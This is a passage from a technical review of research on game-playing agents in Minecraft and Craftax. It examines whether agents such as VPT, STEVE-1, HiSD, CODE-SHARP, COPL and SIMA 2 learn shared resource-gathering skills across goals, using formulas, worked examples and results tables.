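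The agent clearly reused something it had learned from the 12 tasks. Fan and colleagues call it transferable knowledge of hunting and resource collection, but the agent had also learned to walk, turn the camera and hit targets. Pretraining another agent only on tasks without animals, such as digging holes and finding oceans, would show how much of the advantage comes from these general abilities.

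Meinert and colleagues count MineDojo's results as partial evidence of transfer. They note that goals in Minecraft can depend on the same resources and tools, which makes the game promising for studying skill reuse. But they judge that MineDojo's agent evaluations do not directly test whether an agent learns to compose skills hierarchically. For example, when an agent starts an animal task with shears, the evaluation does not show whether it would have gathered the materials to make them.

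### A recent agent trained on thirty tasks

In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to improve an agent that can already play Minecraft. They start from a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and first train it to copy recorded play. The model can express an action as key presses, as a general movement such as walking forward, or by pointing at an object on the screen, and much of their paper concerns how it learns to choose between these formats. The last stage is reinforcement learning on 30 tasks, ten each of mining blocks, killing creatures and crafting items.

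In that stage, the agent attempts each task four times. An attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a separate penalty discourages long outputs. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts that did better than the group's average and less likely to repeat the others. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. If all four fail, the agent cannot learn from them how to succeed, so it needs some competence from imitation before this stage can help.

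Training gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If the agent picks up a log it does not need and still succeeds at the task, training strengthens that detour along with the useful steps, and only the length penalty directly discourages it. By Ngo and colleagues' argument, such detours could become a habit in this way, although He and colleagues do not test for this.

They compare the agent's success on the 30 training tasks with its success on tasks from outside that set, drawn from a suite of more than 800:

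| Kind of task | Training tasks (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining blocks | 70.7 | 40.0 |
| Killing creatures | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Crafting items | 83.7 | 78.8 |
| All tasks | 68.8 | 49.1 |

Crafting carried over almost completely, while mining's success rate fell by more than two fifths. One plausible reason is that crafting one item is physically much like crafting another. In the paper's example, the agent makes an enchanting table entirely through menus. It opens the recipe book, filters it, selects the item and moves the result into its inventory. To mine an unfamiliar block, the agent has to recognise the block, find it and reach it. The agent also does not collect any materials in the crafting example, so a good score on such a task does not mean that it gathers what it needs unprompted.

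The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of transfer. The 30 tasks may be easier on average than the others, which would exaggerate the loss. On the other hand, "unseen" means only that a task was absent from the final stage. The agent had already imitated recordings of general play, which may well have shown people doing some of the unseen tasks.

On the whole suite, He and colleagues report an average success rate of 54.6 per cent for their agent, compared with 3.5 per cent for VPT (2022) and 5.0 per cent for STEVE-1 (2023), both of which learned by imitation. On mining, however, they list their agent at 40.0 per cent, below Game-TARS, another agent from 2025, at 50.1 per cent. VPT and STEVE-1 now play far worse than newer agents, but they remain useful for studying gathering because their training separated learning to gather from learning to follow a goal.

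### Gathering copied from people

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) had its agent play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions a second. To get one log with these controls, an agent that already faces a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row. If it attacked at random half the time, its chance of attacking 60 times in a row would be (1/2)⁶⁰, about one in a quintillion. Rewarding wood does not help an agent that never obtains any, and Baker and colleagues found the task nearly impossible for reinforcement learning from scratch.

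A vast number of online videos show how to play Minecraft, but they do not record which keys the player pressed. To recover these actions, Baker and colleagues hired people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which works out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, since a block that breaks in the following frames shows that the player was striking it. The model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy.

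They then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the result. One part of the policy, an image network, turns each frame into features. Another part, a transformer, reads the sequence of features and predicts the next action. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the player's inferred action and o₁ to oₜ are the frames so far. The sum is small when the policy assigns a high probability to what the player did. This kind of training is called behavioural cloning.

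The formula contains no goal or reward, but the trained model still chopped down trees, turned logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table when left to play for an hour. It averaged 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players.

The model chops trees because the people in the videos did. This is not yet unprompted gathering, because the model has no final goal to use the wood for. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and kept only footage of the mode in which players start with nothing and must gather or craft every item. Those players usually had a use for the wood. The model receives only the frames and the actions, although it may infer part of a player's plan when that helps it predict the next action.

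Baker and colleagues later trained the model further with rewards until it could craft diamond tools. Other researchers taught a version of it to follow instructions, and that version is more relevant here.

### Adding a goal to an imitator

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, turned VPT into a goal-conditioned policy for about 60 dollars' worth of computing. They left its structure almost unchanged. Before the features xₜ of each frame reach the transformer, STEVE-1 adds a term that depends on the goal:

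xₜ → xₜ + Wz + b

The vector z is MineCLIP's embedding of a 16-frame clip that shows the desired result, such as a tree trunk breaking. The network learns the parameters W and b, which convert z into a vector that it adds to the visual features of every frame. This added vector stays the same until the goal changes.

To train the new input, Lifshitz and colleagues needed recordings labelled with goals, but nobody had recorded what the players were trying to do. They used hindsight relabelling, which treats something that happened later in a recording as the player's earlier goal. Suppose a player chops a tree for eight seconds (160 steps) and then digs up dirt for six (120 steps). The procedure picks some later moments at random. If it picks steps 160 and 280, the first 160 steps receive a clip of the tree as their goal, and the next 120 receive a clip of the digging. Lifshitz and colleagues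 call their version packed hindsight relabelling because it fits several goals into one sequence, which lets the network practise switching between goals.

The method does not distinguish steps that help reach a goal from steps that only happen to come before it. If it happened to pick only step 280, all 280 steps would have digging as their goal, and the network would be trained to chop a tree when its goal is to dig dirt. Chance pairings like this should largely average out over many recordings, but regular patterns would not, and players tend to collect wood before doing other things. Relabelled data could therefore teach an agent to gather wood even for goals that don't require it, as well as for those that do.

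The training set contained 54 million frames, or about a month of continuous play. About 39 million came from players hired by Baker and colleagues, and the rest came from versions of VPT.

People usually want to give instructions in words, but the policy learned from clips. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a small second network, called the prior, to turn MineCLIP's embedding of a sentence into the embedding of a suitable clip. They wrote 2,000 instructions to go with video segments, then added 8,000 from a language model and used MineCLIP to find a segment for each.

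Even with a goal input, the policy often ignored its instruction and did what VPT would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they removed the goal from one example in ten, so that the network also learned to act without one. During play, the agent calculates its preferences both ways and combines them:

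logits = (1 + λ) · (logits with the goal) − λ · (logits without the goal)

Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the goal is dirt and the agent can either chop a tree or dig. Without the goal, chopping scores 2.0 and digging scores 0.5. The goal raises digging to 1.5 and leaves chopping at 2.0, so the agent would still chop more often than not. With λ at 5, chopping scores 6 × 2.0 − 5 × 2.0 = 2.0 and digging scores 6 × 1.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 6.5, which raises the probability of digging from 38 to 99 per cent. Guidance exaggerates the difference the goal makes, and the agent did best with λ between 5 and 7.

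Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with a version of VPT that received no goal. With the relevant instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood. These ratios depend both on what VPT collects by default and on how well STEVE-1 follows instructions. The ratio for wood may be the smallest because VPT was already chopping trees. A stricter comparison is with an earlier version of VPT that took written instructions. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as that agent, in episodes half as long.

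The same STEVE-1 network collected very different amounts of dirt depending on the wording of its instruction. It collected 9.2 pieces on average when told to "get dirt", 2.7 when told to collect seeds and 0.7 when told to break a flower. A longer instruction that repeated the request for dirt in several ways raised the average to 26.7. These are all single-step goals, however. For wooden planks, STEVE-1 needed a person to ask for logs first.

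Lifshitz and colleagues trained another agent in the same way and on the same recordings as STEVE-1, but started from random parameters instead of VPT's. It learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. Dirt is usually underfoot, while getting wood requires finding a tree and striking it steadily for about three seconds. STEVE-1's ability to get wood therefore comes largely from pretraining, when the network had no goal input. The later training used about 1 per cent as much computing as pretraining, and seems mainly to have taught the network when to use abilities it already had.

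The agent in *GROOT* (2023) takes a reference video as its instruction. It learns to encode such videos from recordings of play, so it needs neither written labels nor MineCLIP. *GROOT-2* (2024) presents a successor that accepts text as well as video, and tests it on 100 Minecraft tasks. The successor performs similarly with both on most of these tasks, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of instruction share knowledge of the task. Similar scores are weak support for that conclusion, because two separate routines could also work equally well.

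### One network, one routine or several

In all these agents, the goals share parameters because the designer built one network, so the sharing of parameters says little about whether they share a routine. A small example makes the distinction concrete. Suppose a network's tendency to walk up to a tree is

g₁h₁(s) + g₂h₂(s)

where g₁ is 1 if the goal is a plank and 0 otherwise, and g₂ does the same for a stick. The terms h₁ and h₂ are two groups of hidden units, and each has learned to respond to trees. This network contains two routines for the same job. Another network might compute (g₁ + g₂)h(s), with one group of units for both goals. If all these groups respond equally strongly to trees, the two networks behave identically whenever the goal is a plank or a stick, and watching them at work will not distinguish them.

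Real networks may share some parts of gathering across goals but not others. A network that receives the goal as an input can choose one tree for planks and another for sticks, yet use the same units to recognise, approach and strike trees. An experimenter would then want to know which parts are shared.

An ablation could help show whether an agent uses the same routine to get wood for different goals. The experimenter disables the units that matter most for getting wood when the goal is a plank, then changes the goal to a stick. If the agent still gets wood, it had another routine for doing so. If it fails, the experimenter must also check that it can still walk and dig up dirt, because damage to general movement would also keep it from getting wood.

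A transfer test changes the skill through training. The agent practises using an unfamiliar kind of tree only for planks, and the experimenter then checks whether it has also improved at using that tree for sticks. In the example above, practice would change h₁ but not h₂, whereas a change to a shared h would benefit both goals. Shared vision alone could produce some improvement, so the size of the improvement also matters.

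In probing, the experimenter trains a simple classifier to predict from the activity of the hidden units whether the agent is about to approach a tree. The training data includes only episodes where the goal is a plank, and the experimenter then tests the classifier on episodes where the goal is a stick. If it still works, the network represents the approach in a similar way for both goals. The network might not use that representation to choose its actions, so the experimenter would also need to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

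Fan et al. and He et al. ran broader transfer tests. They moved their agents to new tasks, which changes the target as well as the goal, and measured success at the whole task. Their results show that practice on some tasks helps with others, or at least that the agents keep a fair part of their competence on new tasks. The results cannot show whether this transfer comes from a shared gathering routine or from shared abilities in seeing and moving.

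He and colleagues also observed their agent over 20 episodes each of chopping trees and killing sheep. Both tasks go through the same stages of navigating, approaching and interacting. The agent relies more on simple forward movement to reach a tree, which stays still, and adjusts more continually to follow a sheep. Either of the two networks in the example could produce this similarity in outward behaviour. The experiment by Cai and colleagues is another reason not to read too much into it, since their network struggled with two tasks that began the same way.

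STEVE-1 offers better, though indirect, evidence that goals share a routine. It was made by briefly training VPT to follow goals. VPT had already learned to chop trees without any goal input, so that skill could not have been split into a separate version for each instruction. The simpler explanation is that the later training connected several goals to the existing skill rather than building a new one for each. The original skill may still have had several forms, such as one for the start of a game and another for building a house, and the later training could have altered it.

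To find out how a finished network organises its skills, an experimenter has to disable or alter parts of that network. The ablations that Lifshitz et al. and He et al. report in their main experiments instead remove an ingredient of training, such as the pretraining or one of the stages, and then train a new agent, so they show only what an agent needs in order to learn.

Meinert and colleagues make the same point about agents that seem to predict the consequences of their actions. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish how a network represents or computes something, so claims about its internal structure need inspection, ablation or intervention. They cite Li and colleagues, who found that a model encoded the state of an Othello board and that this encoding causally affected its predictions. In a comparable experiment on a crafting agent, researchers would identify the activity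 that leads it to a tree when the goal is a plank, produce the same activity when the goal is a stick, and check whether the agent goes to the tree.

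## Skills discovered from experience or recordings

With both policy sketches and goal-conditioned networks, the designer decides what the goals share, so neither method shows what sharing would emerge without that choice. An algorithm that searches for skills without step labels is a better test. It might find separate skills for wood and stone, one general skill for collecting materials, or behaviours that do not correspond to resources.

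The option-critic searches for skills using reward, but it did much worse on the crafting goals than the labelled sub-policies. Newer methods look for skills in recordings of play or use a language model to propose them.

### Dividing recordings into skills

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSD, a method that finds skills in images alone, without a record of the player's actions or rewards. A person has to set K, the maximum number of skills it may use.

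HiSD works with a list of numbers that summarises each image. It has a prototype for each skill, which is a typical pattern of those numbers. To match frames to skills, it uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. Here the frames are the sources and the skills are the destinations. HiSD looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ C_tk Γ_tk + α R(Γ) + λ D(Γ)

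C_tk measures how much frame t differs from the prototype of skill k, and Γ_tk is how strongly HiSD assigns that frame to that skill. R penalizes assigning different skills to frames close together in time. D penalizes departing from a target division of the frames among the skills, usually equal shares. The weights α and λ set the strength of the two penalties. Because D is only a penalty, a skill can still occupy very few frames or be absent from a recording.

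Suppose an agent is chopping a tree and a grey rock fills most of one frame. The penalty for assigning that frame is 0.6 for the wood skill and 0.4 for the stone skill, so on its own it would go to stone. But the neighbouring frames are all assigned to wood, and if assigning this one to a different skill adds more than 0.2 to the total penalty, it stays in the wood segment.

HiSD then labels each frame with the skill that has the largest share and replaces each run of identical labels with a single symbol. Two seconds of chopping and ten seconds both become a single "wood", as does a stretch in which the agent collects three logs in a row. The sequence shows when the agent gathered wood but not how much.

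### Finding repeated routines

To find routines that combine several skills, HiSD next uses Sequitur, a 1997 algorithm that compresses a sequence by replacing repeated parts with new symbols. As it reads the sequence, Sequitur replaces each repeated pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol and adds a rule that defines the symbol as that pair. If a rule is used only once, Sequitur deletes it and replaces its symbol with the rule's contents.

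Take the sequence wood, table, wood, pickaxe, and repeat it once. With w, t and p for wood, table and pickaxe, Sequitur proceeds as follows:

| Symbols read | Compressed sequence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| w t w p | w t w p | none |
| w t w p w t | A w p A | A = w t |
| w t w p w t w | B p B | B = w t w |
| w t w p w t w p | C C | C = w t w p |

In the third row, the pair "A w" has occurred twice, so Sequitur replaces it with B. A is then used only once, inside B, so Sequitur deletes A and writes B out as "w t w". The same thing happens to B in the last row. The final grammar has one routine for making a wooden pickaxe, and the whole sequence consists of that routine twice.

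HiSD joins all its recordings into one sequence and puts a marker between them that no rule may include. If one recording ends in a pickaxe and another in a sword (s), the sequence is w t w p | w t w s, which Sequitur compresses to B p | B s, with B again standing for "w t w". The two goals now share the routine "wood, table, wood" without anyone having to label it.

However, Sequitur can only find repetition among identical symbols. If the first stage assigned different symbols to gathering wood for a table and gathering wood for a pickaxe, Sequitur could not detect that they are the same activity. Whether an agent has one gathering skill or several therefore depends on how HiSD divides the frames.

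Errors at that stage also break up the routines. If the second repetition contains one stray symbol, as in w t w p | w t x w p, the result is A B | A x B, with A = w t and B = w p, and the complete pickaxe routine is no longer a single unit. In one set of 500 Craftax recordings, every agent made a stone pickaxe through the same steps in the same order, so a perfect analysis would give them all the same structure, but HiSD produced 36. In Minecraft, with skills grouped into 14 categories, it produced a different structure for each of the 500 recordings, compared with 151 structures when the grammar started from the reference labels. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to Sequitur, which treats nearly identical sequences as unrelated.

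### How well the skills match the steps of the game

To score the segments, Harvey and colleagues wrote programs that label each recording from changes in the inventory and similar events. They then measured the overlap between the discovered skills and these reference labels, which is the number of frames in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, if the reference places wood gathering in frames 3 to 12 and HiSD places it in frames 1 to 10, they share 8 frames out of 12, an overlap of 67 per cent.

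HiSD was compared with two earlier methods, CompILE and OMPN, which also divide recordings into skills but require the player's actions as input. CompILE also requires the number of segments in each recording, and OMPN requires the number of levels in the hierarchy. Both received the correct order of the steps, which HiSD did not. The table gives the average overlap as a percentage.

| Recordings | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
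|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone twice each in any order | 63 | 75 | 76 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66 | 30 | 45 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 59 | 27 | 32 |
| Craftax, six different goals | 62 | 49 | 56 |
| Minecraft, 14 skill categories | 38 | 14 | 6 |
| Minecraft, 44 skill categories | 31 | 14 | 6 |

HiSD's advantage over CompILE on the fixed-order pickaxe task is uncertain because their 95 per cent intervals over five runs overlap, at roughly 51 to 81 for HiSD and 27 to 63 for CompILE. The Minecraft intervals do not overlap, but the older methods were at a disadvantage there. They needed a list of distinct actions, which came to 2,385 combinations of keys and mouse movements. Harvey and colleagues also chose the older methods' settings by hand, while they searched for good settings for HiSD.

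The Craftax recordings are also much tidier than ordinary play. A planning program produced them in a version of the game with the whole map in view, no monsters and no need to eat. The Minecraft recordings came from VPT, the imitator trained on online videos, and include wandering and wasted actions. The 38 per cent overlap on the Minecraft recordings means that HiSD found some recognisable structure but assigned many frames to the wrong segments.

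### One gathering skill or one for each resource

HiSD groups different ways of gathering the same thing. In Craftax, it gave the same label to collecting wood from different directions and at different places on the map. It also distinguished gathering wood from using a table when the table stood close to the trees.

The scoring would count it as a mistake if HiSD grouped wood with stone. In recordings where the agent collects only wood and stone, and if the two take equal time, a method that labelled every frame "collect" would overlap with one of the two reference skills by 50 per cent and with the other by nothing, for an average of 25 per cent. It would score poorly despite having found a sensible general skill. Harvey and colleagues also set K to the number of reference skills in their main comparisons, and chose the other settings partly by how well the results matched those references.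 HiSD could therefore learn separate wood and stone skills, and the choice of settings favoured doing so.

A smaller K, meaning fewer skills, could help show whether an agent learns a general gathering skill. On the fixed-order pickaxe task, overlap in a single run fell from 78 per cent with five skills to 40 per cent with three. With only three skills for five steps, some steps must have merged or disappeared. If the wood and stone steps merged, that would be evidence of a general gathering skill, but the overlap score alone doesn't show which steps merged.

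Results under two sets of Minecraft labels also offer some evidence that HiSD learned a single log-gathering skill. One set has 44 categories and treats oak, birch and other logs as separate skills, while the other has 14 and treats them all as one. With 44 categories, HiSD's overlap is 49 per cent if discovered skills are matched to reference skills separately for each recording, but only 12 per cent if one matching has to hold for all recordings. With 14 categories, the figures are much closer, at 43 and 33 per cent. A single log-gathering skill would produce this pattern, because it could match "oak" in one recording and "birch" in another, but only one of them across all recordings. Inconsistent labelling would also lower the second figure, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

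Walking causes a more basic difficulty because the current frame does not show where the agent is going. In a first-person view, an agent crossing a field towards a tree may record almost the same images as one crossing it towards a cliff. HiSD's penalty on changing skills too quickly helps by grouping ambiguous frames with clearer ones nearby, so a few steps just before chopping can join the wood segment. However, this does not determine whether the player used one walking skill with two destinations or two separate skills that look the same.

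Most of these recordings also involve a single goal. Only the Craftax set with six goals tests whether a discovered skill keeps its meaning when the goal changes. On that set, HiSD's overlap was 71 per cent when skills were matched separately for each recording and 53 per cent when one matching was used for all recordings. HiSD thus identified some of the same steps across goals, though these averages cover all five skills rather than wood alone.

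### Turning segments into options

A segment is only a stretch of recorded images, so an agent cannot use it until it becomes a policy. HiSD does need the player's actions for this step. For each discovered skill, Harvey and colleagues trained a sub-policy to copy the recorded actions, and two classifiers to decide where the resulting option can start and where it should stop. Each routine in the grammar becomes a larger option that runs its parts in order. A high-level controller then learns from reward to choose among the options and ordinary actions.

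The test in Craftax gave a reward only for making a wooden pickaxe. The agent with both skills and routines came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps and did better than an agent with the skills alone. An agent with only ordinary actions failed. The controller had not been trained on this goal before, but the skills came from recordings of agents that had to make a wooden pickaxe on the way to a stone one. The controller could also complete most of the recipe by choosing a single suitable routine, without learning separately that a pickaxe needs wood.

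The agent needed many recorded actions. It averaged a reward of 0.11 out of 1 with actions for 200 recordings, and 0.94 with actions for 250. Individual runs tended either to solve the task or to fail completely, so the exact threshold means little.

In Minecraft, the agent with HiSD's routines collected a log in half of its attempts, while an agent with options built from the reference labels succeeded every time. The stopping classifiers were too unreliable to use there, so options mostly ran until a time limit of 512 game ticks (about 26 seconds). This matters little when one log completes the task, but in a longer task, an option that runs on a timer might collect several logs when the agent needs only one.

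### Skills shared across different maps

HiSD's options depend on what the world looks like. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (published in 2026, reporting research completed in 2021), Vereecken, Dickens and Russo instead describe each state by what the agent could soon obtain from it. Each option receives predictions of how every sequence of up to k actions would change the agent's wood, stone and crafted items.

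Suppose there is wood one cell left and one cell up from the agent. Moving left and then up would add one wood wherever this local arrangement occurs, on any map. An option that has learned to move left in that situation will do so on a map it has never encountered. The option could also learn to respond the same way to predicted wood and predicted stone, which would make it a general gathering skill.

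The experiment used 100 random maps of four by four cells, based on the crafting world of Andreas and colleagues. The goal was always to make a hammer, which needs a head and a handle. For each map, Vereecken and colleagues took one solution from each of the other 99 maps and searched for the set of options that made those recorded actions most probable. They then gave the options to a new agent and let it learn the remaining map. The agent got its predictions from a perfect model of the game instead of having to learn them.

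Agents with these options learned faster than an agent without any, and even a single option helped. Predicting three actions ahead worked best. Predicting four ahead made more situations appear different, which probably meant that the options needed more examples. Adding options helped only up to a point, because each one gives the controller another choice to learn about. Longer options leave the controller fewer decisions but fit fewer situations.

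Vereecken and colleagues followed four of the options through 100 runs on one map. In every run, the agent obtained stone, made the head, obtained wood, made the handle and then made the hammer. One option ran mostly at the start, two others took over on alternative routes of equal length, and the fourth appeared mainly towards the end. A general gathering option would have been active twice, before the stone and before the wood, so these options seem to correspond to parts of a journey more than to resources. But every run had the same map and the same order of steps, so an option for fetching stone would be hard to distinguish from one for walking the first part of the route.

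Repeating the search from a different random start produced quite different options. Many sets of options fit the same recordings equally well, so one run could find a general gathering skill and the next a set of route-following skills. Every map also had the same goal, so the experiment demonstrates transfer between layouts but does not test whether different goals share a skill.

### Skills written by a language model

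*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by having a language model write the skills as programs. The model reads the game's source code and proposes skills that build on those already in its archive. It then writes them in Python and selects at most two for testing. A copy of the agent practises these, and each is added to the archive only if the agent's success rate on it rises by more than five percentage points.

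Each program contains a test for success and an ordered list of requirements. Each requirement specifies another program to call when it is not met. The program for a stone pickaxe, for instance, requires wood, stone and a nearby table, in that order. At every step of play, the system starts at the target program and moves to the program for the first unmet requirement, repeating this until it reaches a program with no unmet requirements. The agent then works on that program.

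An agent with an empty inventory therefore looks for a tree and mines a log. It next needs stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, making the pickaxe requires a table, and building the table requires two logs, so the agent mines another log. Building the table uses up both logs, so the agent mines a third for the wooden pickaxe and a fourth for the stone pickaxe. If it starts with logs, the same checks let it skip some of this work.

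All the programs train a single goal-conditioned network, which receives an embedding of the active program's name but no information about the final target. When the active program is "MineWood", the goal input is the same whether the wood will become a table, a sword or a torch. The agent has one shared wood-gathering skill for much the same reason as in policy sketches, except that a language model chose the labels and the system selects steps based on the agent's current state.

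The archive from one long run in the full version of Craftax contains 93 programs. The first 17 on the list cover basic materials and tools, and this is how often they call the three gathering programs directly:

| Gathering program | Direct uses | Programs that call it |
|---|---|---|
| MineWood | 6 | Table, wooden pickaxe, wooden sword, stone pickaxe, stone sword, torch |
| MineStone | 3 | Stone pickaxe, stone sword, furnace |
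| MineCoal | 1 | Torch |

Nine of the 17 programs depend on MineWood directly or indirectly, because mining stone or coal requires a wooden pickaxe and a furnace requires stone. MineWood appears four times in the complete chain for a stone pickaxe. The proportion is probably lower in the rest of the archive, which includes skills for dungeons, mines and sewers, but the early programs often reuse gathering skills.

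The same requirements can also make an agent gather wood it doesn't need. Suppose it has walked away from its table to find stone and returns with one log and one piece of stone. The stone-pickaxe program requires a nearby table, and the program for providing one requires two logs. The agent is therefore sent to mine more wood, even if the old table is a short walk away. The error is in the program's choice of step, which the network carries out as instructed.

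Bornemann and colleagues tested the agent on the 22 achievements of Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. It succeeded in 67.2 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 39.8 per cent for ELLM and 39.2 per cent for OMNI, two earlier methods in which language models propose goals. It made stone pickaxes in 99.7 per cent of attempts and collected diamonds in 16 per cent. It collected wood in only 89.2 per cent of attempts, although it placed a table, which requires wood, in every attempt. The lower figure is probably due to the test, which gave the agent the discovered skill whose name was most similar to the achievement's.

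Another comparison separates having a skill from using it at the right time. Bornemann and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced the linked programs with flat ones, each of which lists a complete sequence of steps. The average fell to 44.2 per cent, and success at collecting stone fell from 99.8 to 20.0 per cent. Because the network was unchanged, the loss came from its instructions. The result combines two problems, since flat programs adapt less to the current situation and the language model made more mistakes when it had to write out every step.

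CODE-SHARP cannot show whether a general "collect" skill would be useful, because its instructions rule one out. They tell the language model to reject any skill whose success condition many different kinds of target can satisfy, on the grounds that such a skill is too vague for other programs to build on. The archive therefore has separate programs for wood, stone and coal. The network may still use much the same routine for all three, since it has one set of parameters and the programs' names probably have similar embeddings. Confirming this would require an ablation or transfer test like those described for goal-conditioned networks.

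The agent also has little opportunity to gather unprompted in the strict sense. Given only the target of a stone pickaxe, the whole system goes to a tree, but the program determines that wood is needed, passes "MineWood" to the network, and then rewards the network for getting the wood.

Much of this knowledge comes from the language model rather than the agent's experience. When Bornemann and colleagues tested a smaller model without the game's source code, it averaged 62.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent with the code. Without the code, the model relied on Minecraft recipes, which differ from Craftax's, and never produced working skills for iron tools or diamonds.

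## Gathering unfamiliar resources and playing unfamiliar games

Asking an agent for a resource it has never collected is one way to test how general its gathering skill is without inspecting the network. For example, an agent that has practised only on wood and stone should also be able to collect sand if it has one routine for finding, approaching and collecting a named thing, but not if it has a separate routine for each resource.

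A test with an unfamiliar resource can wrongly suggest that an agent has a general gathering skill, or that it lacks one. Coal ore in Minecraft looks like stone with black specks, so an agent with only a stone routine might mine coal anyway. An agent with a general skill might fail to collect sand because it does not know the word or does not recognise sand on the screen. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents* (2022) demonstrates the recognition problem in Crafter by changing the appearance of trees, stones, cows and other objects. Agents that had trained on only one version of each object did no better than chance with the new versions, or turned to things that still looked the same, such as water. They may still have known how to collect wood but no longer recognised a tree.

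MineDojo also tested transfer to new tasks, and the discovered options transferred to new grid maps, but neither experiment separated recognising an object from collecting it.

### A map in place of a word

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) separates the two with a method called COPL. When the agent receives an instruction, GPT-4 names a target object, such as a sheep for "harvest wool". A modified version of MineCLIP then divides the agent's view into patches and compares each one with the target's name and about 70 other common Minecraft words. This produces a confidence map, a grid showing the probability that the target appears in each patch. The policy receives the map and the agent's view, but not the target's name.

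A sheep and a bank of sand therefore both appear in the policy's input as a cluster of high numbers. If the policy learns to walk to the cluster and act on whatever is there, it can try the same with any object that MineCLIP can locate.

The map also provides part of the reward during training:

r = mean(m ⊙ k)

Here m is a cleaned-up map with 1 for patches that show the target and 0 for the rest. The grid k weights each patch, from 1 at the centre of the view to about 0.3 at the middle of each edge and 0.1 in the corners. The reward therefore grows as the target gets larger and more central, which encourages the agent to approach and aim instead of watching it from a distance. Agents trained only to hunt cows succeeded in 71.3 per cent of attempts with this reward and 3.8 per cent with MineCLIP's original one.

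To test transfer, Jiang and Lu trained agents on four harvesting tasks: milking a cow, shearing a sheep, picking a flower and cutting leaves. Some agents received the confidence map, while others received a language embedding of either the target's name or the whole instruction. All had the same reward, so only the form of the goal differed. The agents then attempted four new tasks without further training. The table gives success rates as percentages.

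| Task | Confidence map | Target's name | Whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four trained tasks | 75.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Collect water | 46.5 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Shear a mushroom cow | 38.8 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Collect sand | 24.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Collect dirt | 54.0 | 9.5 | 18.3 |
| Average of the four new tasks | 40.8 | 16.7 | 19.7 |

The three kinds of agent were about equally good at the trained tasks, so the map's advantage on new tasks is unlikely to come from better general gathering skill. More likely, the agents with language embeddings could not match unfamiliar names to objects. Agents have become far more capable since 2024, but this comparison is still useful because it changes only one thing.

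Water, sand and dirt were new to the policy but not to MineCLIP, since all three words are on the list of common words that Jiang and Lu compiled from the subtitles of MineCLIP's training videos. COPL therefore shows that a policy can apply its routine to objects it has not practised on if another model identifies them.

On sand, the agent with the map may have carried over the skill of reaching the material but not of breaking it. Jiang and Lu ended an attempt if the agent collected dirt instead, and they report what share of the collected items were sand. Together with the success rates, these shares imply that the agent collected dirt in roughly 10 per cent of attempts and neither material in about two thirds, so mistaking dirt for sand explains only a small share of its failures. One likely cause of the rest is that breaking sand takes several strikes in a row, while every trained task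 needed only one click at the right moment.

A separate experiment on hunting fits this explanation. Agents with the map succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts on the four animals they had trained on and 48.1 per cent on four new ones. Hunting any of these animals takes the same sequence of chasing, aiming and striking, so the agent had less to learn about each new target. However, three of the new animals had longer time limits because they take more hits to kill, so the two averages are hard to compare exactly.

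COPL's designers removed the target's name from the policy's input, which makes it harder to learn a separate routine for each name, so COPL does not show that agents form a general skill on their own. The designers also left out the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" would produce the same map, and the policy has to infer the action from the picture and its training. Jiang and Lu excluded unfamiliar actions from their main tests, and found that the agents did poorly when told to dig a hole.

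### One agent for many games

A new game can change the graphics, menus and rules as well as the object to be gathered, and the same resource may require a different tool. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in a range of commercial video games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models for text and images.

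The SIMA Team trained the new agent in three research environments and seven commercial games, including the survival game Valheim and the mining game Hydroneer. Most of the data came from people playing. Some players described their actions afterwards, so their descriptions, as with hindsight relabelling, may not match what they originally intended. In other sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. The team added a smaller set of recordings for which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue. The agent learned to imitate all this data, then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, using only the same ten environments.

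The evidence from games outside training is a mixture of measurements and demonstrations:

| Environment | In training? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training environments | Yes | Success rates on new starting positions |
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | No | Success rates on automatically checked tasks |
| Minecraft, 50 MineDojo tasks | No | Success rates from 15 starting configurations per task |
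| The Gunk, an adventure game | No | Demonstration of the first 15 to 20 minutes, with a person giving instructions |
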